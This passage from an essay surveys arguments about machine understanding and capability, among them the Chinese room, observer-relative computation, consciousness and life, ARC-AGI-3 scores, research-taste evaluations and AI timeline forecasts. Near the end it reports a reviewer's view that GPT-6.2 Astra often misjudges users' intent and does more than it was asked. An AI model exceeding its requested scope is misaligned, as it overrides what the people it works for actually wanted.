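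A network that has to predict recipes, love letters and scientific papers does better if it learns something about what produced them, including how eggs behave in a hot pan and what jealous people do. Lupyan and colleagues think this is why training on language gives networks such broad abilities, and that language does something similar for people. People who lose language after a stroke, for example, can find it hard to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. Some also do worse on reasoning tests that use no words.

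The neuroscientist Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is for communicating and that human thought doesn't depend on it, because the brain areas that respond to sentences don't respond when someone does arithmetic or thinks about what another person believes. Lupyan and colleagues answer that language may help to build an ability that later works without it. People who lose language as adults can usually still work out what others believe, but deaf children who have had no sign language struggle to learn this.

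The argument about machines doesn't depend on who is right about brains. A fair test would compare similar networks trained with and without language on tasks that use no words. Lupyan and colleagues predict that the networks trained without language would struggle with analogies and with reasoning about other people's beliefs. Video-trained systems such as V-JEPA 2 have a narrow range of abilities, which fits the prediction, but this could also be because developers have put far more effort into language models and many of the tests are verbal.

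If the argument is right, the reliance on human text that Harnad calls parasitic is also what makes language models so capable. It gives them access to what people with senses have noticed and thought worth naming, but less access to what nobody bothers to put into words, which was LeCun's complaint.

### What a missing sense takes away

Some of what a text-only system lacks makes little difference to what it can do. Chalmers compares such a system to Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she learns what it is like to see red. Chalmers doubts that this would let her answer any new questions if she reasons perfectly, though it might make some questions about colour easier for an ordinary person. Before seeing red, Mary lacked acquaintance with it but could already talk and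 reason about it competently.

Other gaps do limit competence. Text contains little information about exactly how a wet plate slips, though recordings can supply much of it, as they did for Figure's household robots. Nobody learns to ride a bicycle just by reading about it, because riding takes practice and feedback from a body. For non-physical work, the evidence gives little reason to think that a lack of senses severely limits ability.

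A system also needs some input to find out about its present surroundings. A blind expert on colour can explain why fire engines are red but can't tell whether the shirt in her hand is red. With a device that detects the colour of cloth and speaks its name, she can sort her laundry correctly, but she still won't know what red looks like.

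## Would a machine that performed as well as a person still lack understanding?

Some philosophers think a machine could do whatever a person does while understanding and feeling nothing. It would relate to everything as the blind woman with the colour detector relates to colour. This is a claim about minds and does not by itself imply any limit on what machines can do.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a machine could perform as well as a person and still lack understanding is the Chinese room, which the philosopher John Searle described in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was arguing against "strong AI", the view that a computer running the right program literally understands. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written programs that answered questions about simple stories. In a typical story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out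 without paying. A reader can tell, without being told, that he didn't eat it.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined doing such a program's work by hand:

1. He sits in a locked room, and people outside pass in Chinese writing. It consists of background information, a story and some questions, but to him it is all squiggles.
2. A rulebook in English tells him how to match the symbols by shape and which ones to pass back.
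3. The symbols he passes back are answers as good as a native speaker's.
4. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way.

To the people outside the Chinese room, Searle's answers in Chinese are as good as his answers in English, but he understands only the English. A computer running the program he follows has nothing that he lacks, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

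According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rulebook and his notes, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

This assumes that if anything in Searle's head understood Chinese, he would too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes an objection from the philosopher David Cole. Suppose someone asks in Chinese what the room's occupant had for breakfast. The reply won't describe Searle's breakfast or reflect his memories and opinions. If the program creates any understanding, that understanding belongs to a second mind, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is no evidence against that mind. Searle complained that the only reason to believe in a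 second mind is that the answers are good, and that relying on them begs the question. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that there is no second mind.

In the robot reply, the computer also has a camera and limbs. Searle responded by imagining himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols come from the camera and others move the legs. He wouldn't know which were which, and would understand no more than before. He gave a similar answer to the idea of simulating every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain, imagining a man who opens and shuts valves in a huge system of water pipes. In both answers, Searle again looks for understanding in the man and dismisses the system.

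The room is also hard to picture at a realistic size. A language model with 70 billion weights does roughly 140 billion additions and multiplications for each token. Searle, doing one a second without sleep, would need about 4,400 years to produce one token. An intuition about a man with some papers may be a poor guide to a system like that, though slowness alone doesn't show that the intuition is wrong.

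The philosopher Ned Block gave a clearer example of performance without understanding in 1981. He imagined a machine that looks up its replies in a table, which contains a sensible reply for every possible typed conversation up to a certain length. There are finitely many such conversations, so the table could exist in principle, although it would be far too big to build. The machine would pass any typed test up to that length, but hardly anyone would credit it with understanding.

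Whether a machine that performed as well as a person would understand therefore depends partly on what "understand" means. If understanding Chinese means being able to answer new questions, explain jokes and correct mistakes, the machine would understand it. If understanding requires a certain kind of inner process, Block's table doesn't understand, and other machines might or might not. If it requires experience, good performance doesn't settle whether the machine understands. Searle wrote that his adding machine had "calculating capacities, but no intentionality", where intentionality means being about something.

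### Storms and sums

Searle also pointed out that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he saw no more reason to expect a simulation of understanding to understand anything.

The comparison works for storms, whose effects require water, but not for calculators. If a program imitates every circuit of a pocket calculator and someone enters 17 × 24, the screen shows 408, which is the real answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains that on the cautious view called "weak AI", even a computer's calculation is only "as-if" calculation. Even on that view, someone could still use the result to pay a bill.

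Whether a simulation can make the real product depends on whether that product requires a particular material. A simulated leaf makes no sugar, but a simulated chess player can win a real game. Chess moves, proofs and translations are medium-independent in Piccinini's sense, because the same pattern can exist in ink or electric current. A mechanical heart is a mixed case, because it pumps real blood but doesn't release the hormones that a living heart does.

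The storm comparison leaves open whether understanding is like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce, or like arithmetic, which it does. Searle thought understanding was a biological product, like milk. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) reply that calling something a simulation doesn't show that it isn't conscious. A critic has to identify what the simulation lacks.

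By their standard, a machine has the same organisation as a brain only if its parts affect one another as the brain's parts do, including when someone disturbs them. Block's table would fail this test, and they don't claim that present computers would pass. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical pattern of cause and effect, argue that an ordinary computer could imitate a conscious system perfectly without being conscious, so the dispute is not about ability.

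### Does computation need an observer?

Another argument against machine minds is that computation exists only relative to someone's description. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, illustrate this with an electronic gate that has two inputs:

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | Reading 5 volts as "true" | Reading 0 volts as "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
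| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The gate computes AND on the first reading and OR on the second. The voltages are the same either way, so Bishop and Nasuto conclude that which function the gate computes depends on the observer. They concede that more complex systems have fewer consistent readings.

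Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, builds a general argument on this idea. He works at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he isn't speaking for his employer. The fallacy in his title is to mistake an abstract description of a physical process for the process itself. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A computer's physical states change continuously. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real event.
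2. A computation has separate symbols, such as 0 and 1, and both of those voltages may count as the same symbol.
3. Physics doesn't supply this alphabet. Someone has to group the voltages and assign symbols to them.
4. Only a being with concepts can do that, and concepts come from experience.
5. So computation presupposes an experiencing "mapmaker" and cannot create one.

Lerchner imagines a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. The series could be a melody, the same melody backwards or a list of stock prices, depending on the key someone uses to read it.

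Chalmers's account of causal structure gives one reply. It requires a description of a system to fit what the system would have done in other circumstances, as well as what it did. This requirement rules out Putnam's rock, and it also blocks Bishop's argument that if computation were enough for consciousness, rocks would be conscious too. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, Ma and Kanai (2026) use it against examples like the melody, since most descriptions that fit a single run fail once the inputs change.

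AND and OR both pass this test, since each correctly predicts every output voltage, but they differ only in their labels. Ma and Kanai compare such relabelling to swapping the axes of a graph, which leaves the angles of a triangle drawn on it unchanged. If a mind depends on the pattern of causes, it doesn't matter which voltage we call "true".

Mechanistic accounts such as Piccinini's challenge the third step, because a computer's own parts do much of the grouping. People choose to call a high voltage "1", but whether it switches the next transistor doesn't depend on what they call it. If 2.0 and 2.1 volts both switch it, the circuit itself groups them together. Lerchner accepts that circuits settle into stable states but denies that this makes the states symbols. On Piccinini's account, though, computation doesn't require symbols with meanings. Meaning may still require the mapmaker, but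 that is the symbol grounding question again, and it doesn't show that computation needs an observer.

Bishop and Nasuto answer that two machines with "the same organisation" share only an abstract type, and someone has to decide which systems belong to it. But the same objection applies to their own view that consciousness depends on a self-maintaining metabolism, because they allow different physical processes to play this role in different organisms. "Self-maintaining" is then an abstract type too, and if types depend on observers, whether something is alive would also depend on an observer.

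Even if Lerchner were right, that would not limit a machine's performance. Lerchner calls highly capable general AI a "non-sentient tool".

### Consciousness and life

Lerchner, Bishop and Nasuto all allow that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical processes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation (*The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, 2026). He argued in his 2021 book *Being You* that the brain's most basic job is to keep the body alive, which it does partly by predicting and controlling things like heart rate and blood pressure. He thinks emotions are what this control feels like from the inside. A computer running a language model has no body to keep alive.

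Lerchner objects that views like Seth's are empirical and miss what he considers a logical mistake. But being empirical seems an advantage here, because Seth's view does not depend on the disputed claim about observers. The evidence is hard to interpret, however. Bishop and Nasuto cite N. Ganesh's argument that every creature we confidently call conscious both processes information and has the relevant physical makeup, so the data can't show that computation is enough. By the same reasoning, the data can't show that life is necessary.

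Nasuto and colleagues built a mobile robot controlled by living rat neurons grown on a grid of electrodes. Bishop and Nasuto report that it showed no sign of understanding or independent agency, and conclude that living tissue isn't enough for understanding without an organism that maintains itself. The robot is weak evidence for their view, since the culture of neurons might lack understanding only because it is small and poorly organised.

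Like Searle and Lerchner, Seth doesn't think his view rules out more capable machines. He considers AI systems arguably already intelligent in some ways, and he expects them to get smarter.

### From experience to ability

Bishop and Nasuto do draw a conclusion about ability. They grant that language models can reason, compose and translate, often as well as competent people as far as anyone can tell from the results. But they define artificial general intelligence as the full replication of human intelligence in all areas of life, and hold that computation alone cannot achieve it. Their argument, in outline, is:

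1. Human consciousness affects what people do.
2. Computation is only a description of physical processes, so consciousness can't act through it.
3. So a system that does nothing but compute can't reproduce everything a conscious person can cause.
4. So it can't replicate human intelligence across all of life.

Bishop and Nasuto's first premise links experience to ability, and they describe it as "at least possible". They sketch three ways it could be true. Karl Popper and John Eccles proposed that the mind influences which chance events happen at synapses. Penrose and Stuart Hameroff appeal to quantum processes in tiny tubes inside nerve cells. Tom Froese suggests that experience makes a difference when physics allows several futures, as in creative thought. Bishop and Nasuto leave open whether any of these is right, so their unqualified "cannot" is stronger than the premise allows.

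A simpler form of the premise is plausible, since pain does seem to make people pull their hands away from hot stoves. But a robot with a temperature sensor can pull its arm away too, so pain isn't the only thing that can produce this behaviour. Lerchner also thinks that experience has physical effects, yet he accepts that machines can imitate the behaviour without it. To show that there are limits to what machines can do, Bishop and Nasuto need the stronger premise that some tasks require consciousness, and they don't identify such a task.

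A computer could hold a typed conversation of limited length by following Block's table, so this can't be the task that requires more than computation. The table doesn't show that a program of practical size could do as well, but Bishop and Nasuto claim that computation can't do the task even in principle. If consciousness only makes some tasks more efficient, they would need evidence of how much computation it saves.

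The second premise has a different problem. They say that a brain's physical processes cause everything it does, and that the computational description causes nothing. The same must then be true of a computer. Its electric currents can move a robot's arm however we describe them, so the machine has causal powers although the description has none.

Bishop and Nasuto also appeal to mathematics. The biologist Robert Rosen argued that an organism's self-producing organisation is more than a collection of mechanisms, and his student Aloisius Louie developed this into a proof that a system has such organisation either completely or not at all. Even if this argument is right, it concerns how a system makes and repairs itself, not which problems it can solve. Bishop and Nasuto accept that an AI network could anticipate events without being alive.

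If creative thought needs experience, as Froese suggests, machines that lack experience should fail at original work. The AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture is evidence against his suggestion in mathematics, unless the models that found the proof were conscious.

Some roles do depend on experience. A widow may want to talk to someone who has also lost a husband. A machine could find better words than any of her friends, but if it has never felt anything, it can't be that someone. If "all areas of life" includes such roles, a machine without experience will fall short however well it does every task.

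## If human thought is not computation, must machines fall short?

To say more than that machines can't fill certain personal roles, the critics need another premise. Suppose they are right that people do not think by computing. A conclusion about machines then follows only if the argument runs like this:

1. People have some ability, such as seeing what matters in a new situation, because of a process that is not computation.
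2. Nothing else could produce that ability.
3. So a machine that only computes cannot have it.

Most of the critics' evidence supports the first premise. The chemistry of the brain, the way cells maintain themselves and the influence of needs and feelings bear on how people think. The second premise is about any system that could do the same job as human thought, and we can learn much less about that from facts about people.

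### Birds and aircraft

Birds fly by flapping their wings, and airliners don't. Someone who had watched inventors fail with flapping machines might have concluded that flight requires muscles and feathers. The mistake is easy to see now, because the lift on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC,

where ρ is the density of the air, v is the speed, S is the area of the wing, and C depends on the wing's shape and its angle to the air. The equation applies to a gliding albatross and to a Boeing, and it has no term for feathers. A bird's wing provides both lift and thrust. In 1799 George Cayley sketched an aircraft that separated the two jobs, with a fixed wing for lift, and later engineers added engines.

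The comparison shows that the second premise needs its own evidence, but not that the premise is false, because thinking differs from flying in relevant ways. Engineers can use the lift equation to work out whether a wing will hold up an aircraft before they build it. AI developers have no equivalent for intelligence, so they learn what a network can do mainly by training and testing it.

It is also easier to tell whether something is flying than whether it is generally intelligent. Majumdar argues that no algorithm could solve every problem, since some are undecidable, and that if those are excluded, "general" means only "able to solve the problems that remain".

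Aircraft do only part of what birds do. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew about 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without eating. No aircraft of that weight could do the same, and none finds its own food or raises young. Jaeger's definition of general intelligence, which includes setting one's own goals, is a little like defining "flying" as living the way birds do, which would mean that aircraft don't fly.

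Several critics name an ability they think computation can't supply. For Penrose it is mathematical insight, for Landgrebe and Smith it is coping with situations absent from the training data, and for Roli and colleagues it is finding new uses for things. A single machine with the ability is enough to refute such a claim, but a machine without it supports the claim only weakly, because the next one may succeed. The AI proof of the local smoothing conjecture counts against Penrose's claim, and the forecasting contests count against Landgrebe and Smith's.

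### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test that bears on what machines can do in unfamiliar surroundings. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, the player turns a hub and lengthens or shortens the mechanisms attached to it. The games require no language or general knowledge beyond very basic ideas. The foundation tried them on about 500 members of the public, not selected for skill at puzzles, and people could solve all of them.

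The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), put the leading models below 1 per cent. Later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*:

| Month (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best available | under 1% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
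| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups use the same trained network with different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that determines which tools it can use and what it retains between requests. In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Decoder reports that this setup discards the model's reasoning after each action. The adapted setup keeps the reasoning and summarises it when it gets too long.

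The dispute about which score to use began in July, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported how the two settings affected GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the standard setup, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with both settings enabled. ARC Prize replied that it leaves out such settings to compare companies fairly, though it now publishes both scores.

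The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing the model with people, because human players remember why they made their last move. Someone who forgot this after every turn and had only a notepad to rely on would also play badly. The adapted setup doesn't give the model the rules of the games, so it still has to work them out.

GPT-6 Astra worked out the games quickly. In the adapted setup, it took fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded. Its analysis found that the model turned each game into a compact set of symbols and rules. One plan in the model's notes reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists changes to the numbered mechanisms in order.

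Running the whole test in the adapted setup cost about $17,000 to $23,000, while the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they attempted. The energy a person's brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. Chirimuuta's point that brains run on very little energy therefore still holds, even where a machine does the task better.

The results also bear on Roli and colleagues' robot, which had to open a coconut with an engine block and got no sign of progress until it had finished. ARC-AGI-3 is similarly difficult because its games give few clues that the player is nearing the goal. GPT-6 Astra managed these games without wandering at random. An algorithm can therefore discover what matters in an unfamiliar environment, at least if the environment is simple enough.

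These games are small worlds in Jaeger's terms, because the same action always has the same effect, each game has an ending, and a designer chose the goal. ARC Prize gives similar reasons for not calling GPT-6 Astra generally intelligent. OpenAI was less cautious. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, closed the model's press briefing with those words. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, which puzzle games measure only very indirectly.

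Marcus (2026) thought GPT-6 Astra was a genuine advance but expected it to have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). In another post, *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he accused enthusiasts of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole.

### Choosing experiments

Scientific research is much less like a small world, because most of the experiments one could run would be a waste of time. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose among them. They wrote eight research problems in machine learning, such as how to select training data for a language model, and have kept the details secret. Each attempt went like this:

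1. The "Researcher", which was either a model or a human expert, described an experiment in words.
2. A separate AI system, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran the experiment and reported the results.
3. The Researcher decided what to try next.
4. This continued until the experiments had used 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, or until five days had passed.

The division of labour meant that programming skill did not affect the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. If the expert needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a score and the model needed 10, the model's "compute multiplier" was 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) and cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

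The leading models' multiplier had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, however long they took, had doubled only every 14.6 months and showed no sign of speeding up. Models' speed at reaching good solutions is therefore improving much faster than their ability to find excellent ones.

The experts still had some advantages. The best of them first measured how much a result varied when they repeated the experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The problems also came with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the experts Opus 5 was compared with had been able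 to see their scores.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model classify 540 of the models' submitted solutions for originality. These solutions followed a known recipe, combined known methods or changed a method's structure. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts. The human solutions contained no inventions either; 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent followed a known recipe and 8 per cent changed something structural. People do invent methods in machine learning, but evidently not often in 40 hours on a set problem, so the lack of inventions by models is weak evidence that machines can't invent.

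Choosing the problem is a different skill, and the one Jaeger considers fundamental. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides a rough measure of it by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 per cent of 92 pairs, where guessing would give 50 per cent. The paper estimates that people agree with one another 77 per cent of the time. The researchers could be wrong about which proposal would turn out better, but on this evidence models are much further behind people at judging research plans than at carrying them out.

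### Is this still scaled deep learning?

The forecast was that training large networks would find the right computation. A sceptic could say that a network with a harness, a notebook and a code interpreter is not just a large trained network, so its success is weak evidence about scaling.

Training by reward doesn't raise this problem, because it adjusts the same weights in the same kind of small steps as training on text, and developers can also scale it up by using more computing power. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as a product of both kinds of training, along with work on alignment. Tools and harnesses are different, because they are ordinary programs that run outside the network.

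The scores help to separate the network's contribution from the harness's. Under the standard setup, OpenAI's score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in two months, and most of that rise must have come from the new network. Changing the harness while keeping the same network then raised the score to 99.9 per cent. The gain from the harness also depends on the network, because the extra memory only helps a model that has worked out something useful to store.

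Engineering can also make up for some lack of size. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent around an open model with 176 billion weights, which he compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests guesses about a game in short bursts of actions, and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. The network is not trained on the test games. The best version scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many small choices in design and training rather than any one component. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test of static puzzles, his system scored 87.22. Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on that test.

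Marcus also saw support for his own view in GPT-6 Astra's notes. He had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, and he found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product builds them. When it could run code, the model went further and wrote small programs for each game. For the maze, it wrote one program to find a path, others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Marcus is right that the model relies heavily on symbols, but he had expected engineers to have to provide the symbolic machinery. Here they provided only a general-purpose programming language, and the trained network wrote the programs itself.

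The results support a forecast about large trained networks that also have memory and tools. They are poor evidence for the older idea that bigger networks and more text would be enough, an idea hardly any developers now rely on. The distinction matters little to critics who deny that human thought is computation, since the software that supplies memory and tools computes just as the network does.

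### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A high score may also mean less than it seems to. *Why machines will still not rule the world* devotes much of its argument to this point, and its main example is SWE-bench, a coding test made up of 2,294 real problems from public software projects. A model solves a problem if its repair passes the project's own automatic tests. Leading models solved nearly 80 per cent of the problems in a subset that people had checked.

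In February 2026 OpenAI said it would stop reporting scores on that subset. Its staff had audited 138 problems on which a strong model was unreliable and found serious faults in the description or the checks of 59.4 per cent of them. Some checks rejected working repairs. They also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, presumably because both the test and the projects were public.

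Memorised solutions raise a model's score, while checks that reject good repairs lower it. Landgrebe and Smith are right that the test can't establish how good the models are, but the audit alone doesn't show that they are bad. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a later version with private code, when it launched. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that its problems were also longer and harder, so leaked answers account for only part of the difference in scores.

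They give other examples. Some commercial models could fill in wrong options that researchers had hidden from multiple-choice questions, which is hard to do without having seen the test. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately entered many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith connect all this with Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

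These complaints are good reasons to distrust high scores on old, public tests, but they have less force against ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the organisers report the best scores only on puzzles they have not published. Leaks are still possible because a company's model has to see the hidden games to play them. But the program that won the 2026 contest, with a score of 72.56 per cent, can run offline. Companies may also have trained their models on many similar games of their own, which would make the test more familiar without giving away the answers.

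Success at ARC-AGI-3 doesn't contradict Landgrebe and Smith's thesis, which is about complex systems, because the games follow fixed rules and are therefore logic systems. This is a better reply for them than contamination, but it doesn't apply to forecasts of elections and markets, which are complex systems. Contamination can't explain those forecasts or the new mathematical proofs, because there were no answers to leak.

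TasteVal falls in between. Its problems were new and secret when the first models attempted them. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken first place, but suspects that some information had leaked by then.

Landgrebe and Smith claim that general intelligence in machines is impossible, but they do not treat bad tests as proof of this. They write that the failures of particular tests are accidental. They also accept that models have kept improving, though more modestly, on tests designed to prevent contamination.

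### Decoys

Better tests would not satisfy van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues, who call today's systems decoys. In *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?*, Guest (2025) objects to any testing of machines with psychology experiments. She argues that researchers who use such tests already assume that the machine is the kind of thing that has a psychology, which is what the tests were supposed to establish. She also rejects the assumption that if a system's outputs correlate with people's, it must work as people do.

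She instead defines AI as a relationship in which a device seems to take over some human mental work. On this definition an alarm clock is AI, because it replaced the "knocker-upper" who walked the streets waking people for work. She thinks a chatbot gets credit for the thinking of the people whose writing and ratings went into it, because their labour is hidden.

Guest's objection works well against anyone who infers a human-like mind from human-like answers. Such inferences can be wrong, as Centaur's inhuman memory for digits showed. But an alarm clock wakes people on time whether or not it has a psychology, and Guest's own classification rates an ordinary calculator as better at arithmetic than an unaided adult. If a device can do one kind of mental work better than a person without having a mind, lacking a mind doesn't limit how many kinds it can do.

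Hidden labour explains much of what language models know, but it can't explain success at something no person had done. The people whose writing trained GPT-6 Astra had never seen the hidden games, and nobody gave it the rules while it played.

Calling such systems "decoys" can also be a prediction that they will fail careful tests. ARC-AGI-3 was a careful test, designed around something that was easy for people and very hard for machines, and the difference in scores lasted about six months. If the claim is instead that nothing a machine does could count as thinking, no test can support or refute it, and it implies no limit on what machines will do.

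### What people still do differently

One large remaining difference between children and language models is how much language they need. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, about 250,000 times as much language as a child hears in ten years. Since 2023, researchers have run a contest called BabyLM for models trained on at most 100 million words, a limit meant to match a child's exposure. The best of these models learn a good deal of grammar but fall far short of a ten-year-old's abilities.

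The comparison is rough, because Qwen3 also learned over a hundred languages, computer code and a great deal of science, while a child also learns by seeing, touching and talking with people. Developers also have to train a network only once, since they can then copy it as often as they like. Needing so much data limits a network's ability mostly where data is scarce, as with the feel of a wet plate or the unwritten habits of a particular office.

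A network that needs trillions of words to train can still learn fast afterwards. GPT-6 Astra discovered the rules of new games in fewer moves than people, without any change to its weights. It kept what it had learned in its working text, which it can reread as it goes, much as the transformers in the shell-game experiment kept track of the cups.

Learning on the job is therefore hard for models mainly because they have trouble keeping what they learn. With its weights fixed, a model starts a new task with only what its training, notes and instructions supply. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent in the standard setup, where it had to rely on notes, and 100 per cent in the adapted one, which shows how much it can lose even within a single game. Models are getting better at sustaining progress over several days. In TasteVal, 21 per cent of GPT-5's attempts found a better solution after the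 first 30 of their 40 hours of chip time, compared with 43 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. But those attempts lasted five days at most, and an employee may take a year to become really useful.

Models can also be bad at judging what someone wants. Mowshowitz says GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". He writes that it solves extremely hard problems, but often misjudges what the user meant and does more than it was asked to. He is only one reviewer, but he reports that most of the feedback he saw was negative, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had more to do to make its new models pleasant to work with. Dreyfus would have recognised the complaint that a system can find what matters in a puzzle, where success is well defined, and still miss what is important to the person giving the instructions.

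None of this shows that the missing abilities require something other than computation. Updating weights without damaging old knowledge and learning language from less text are hard engineering problems, but nobody has given a reason why an algorithm couldn't solve them. A critic who relies on these differences has to explain why they would persist, which brings back the second premise.

### Forecasts of different things

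Forecasters disagree about how long the remaining differences will last. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute gave much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), based on a panel it had polled in April and May:

| Forecasters | Milestone | Forecast |
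|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Panel of experts | AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it happens this century |
| Panel of superforecasters | Same as the experts | Median 2047, if it happens this century |

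The panel's milestone covers more occupations but sets a lower standard of performance. It requires success in *every* non-physical occupation, so a single exception would delay it. If counselling the bereaved, say, depends on having lost someone, the exception could be permanent. The other milestone's "virtually all" allows for a few such exceptions, but it requires beating top experts, which is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile. The wording alone can hardly account for a gap of about twenty years.

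Timing explains some of it, because the panel answered when the leading models were still failing almost all of ARC-AGI-3, and before AI systems had won a forecasting contest or proved the local smoothing conjecture. Its members might give earlier dates now.

A deeper disagreement is whether AI will speed up its own development. The AI Futures Project's main evidence that it will is an estimate that AI is already accelerating research at one leading company. If this soon leads to better AI, the remaining problems with memory and data may not last long, because AI will be working on them too.

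Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's model of this process. The probability that better choice of experiments alone would be enough to set off self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, not a forecast, because it assumes that a trend from tasks with clear scores, each run on a single chip, also holds for the far larger experiments inside the leading companies.
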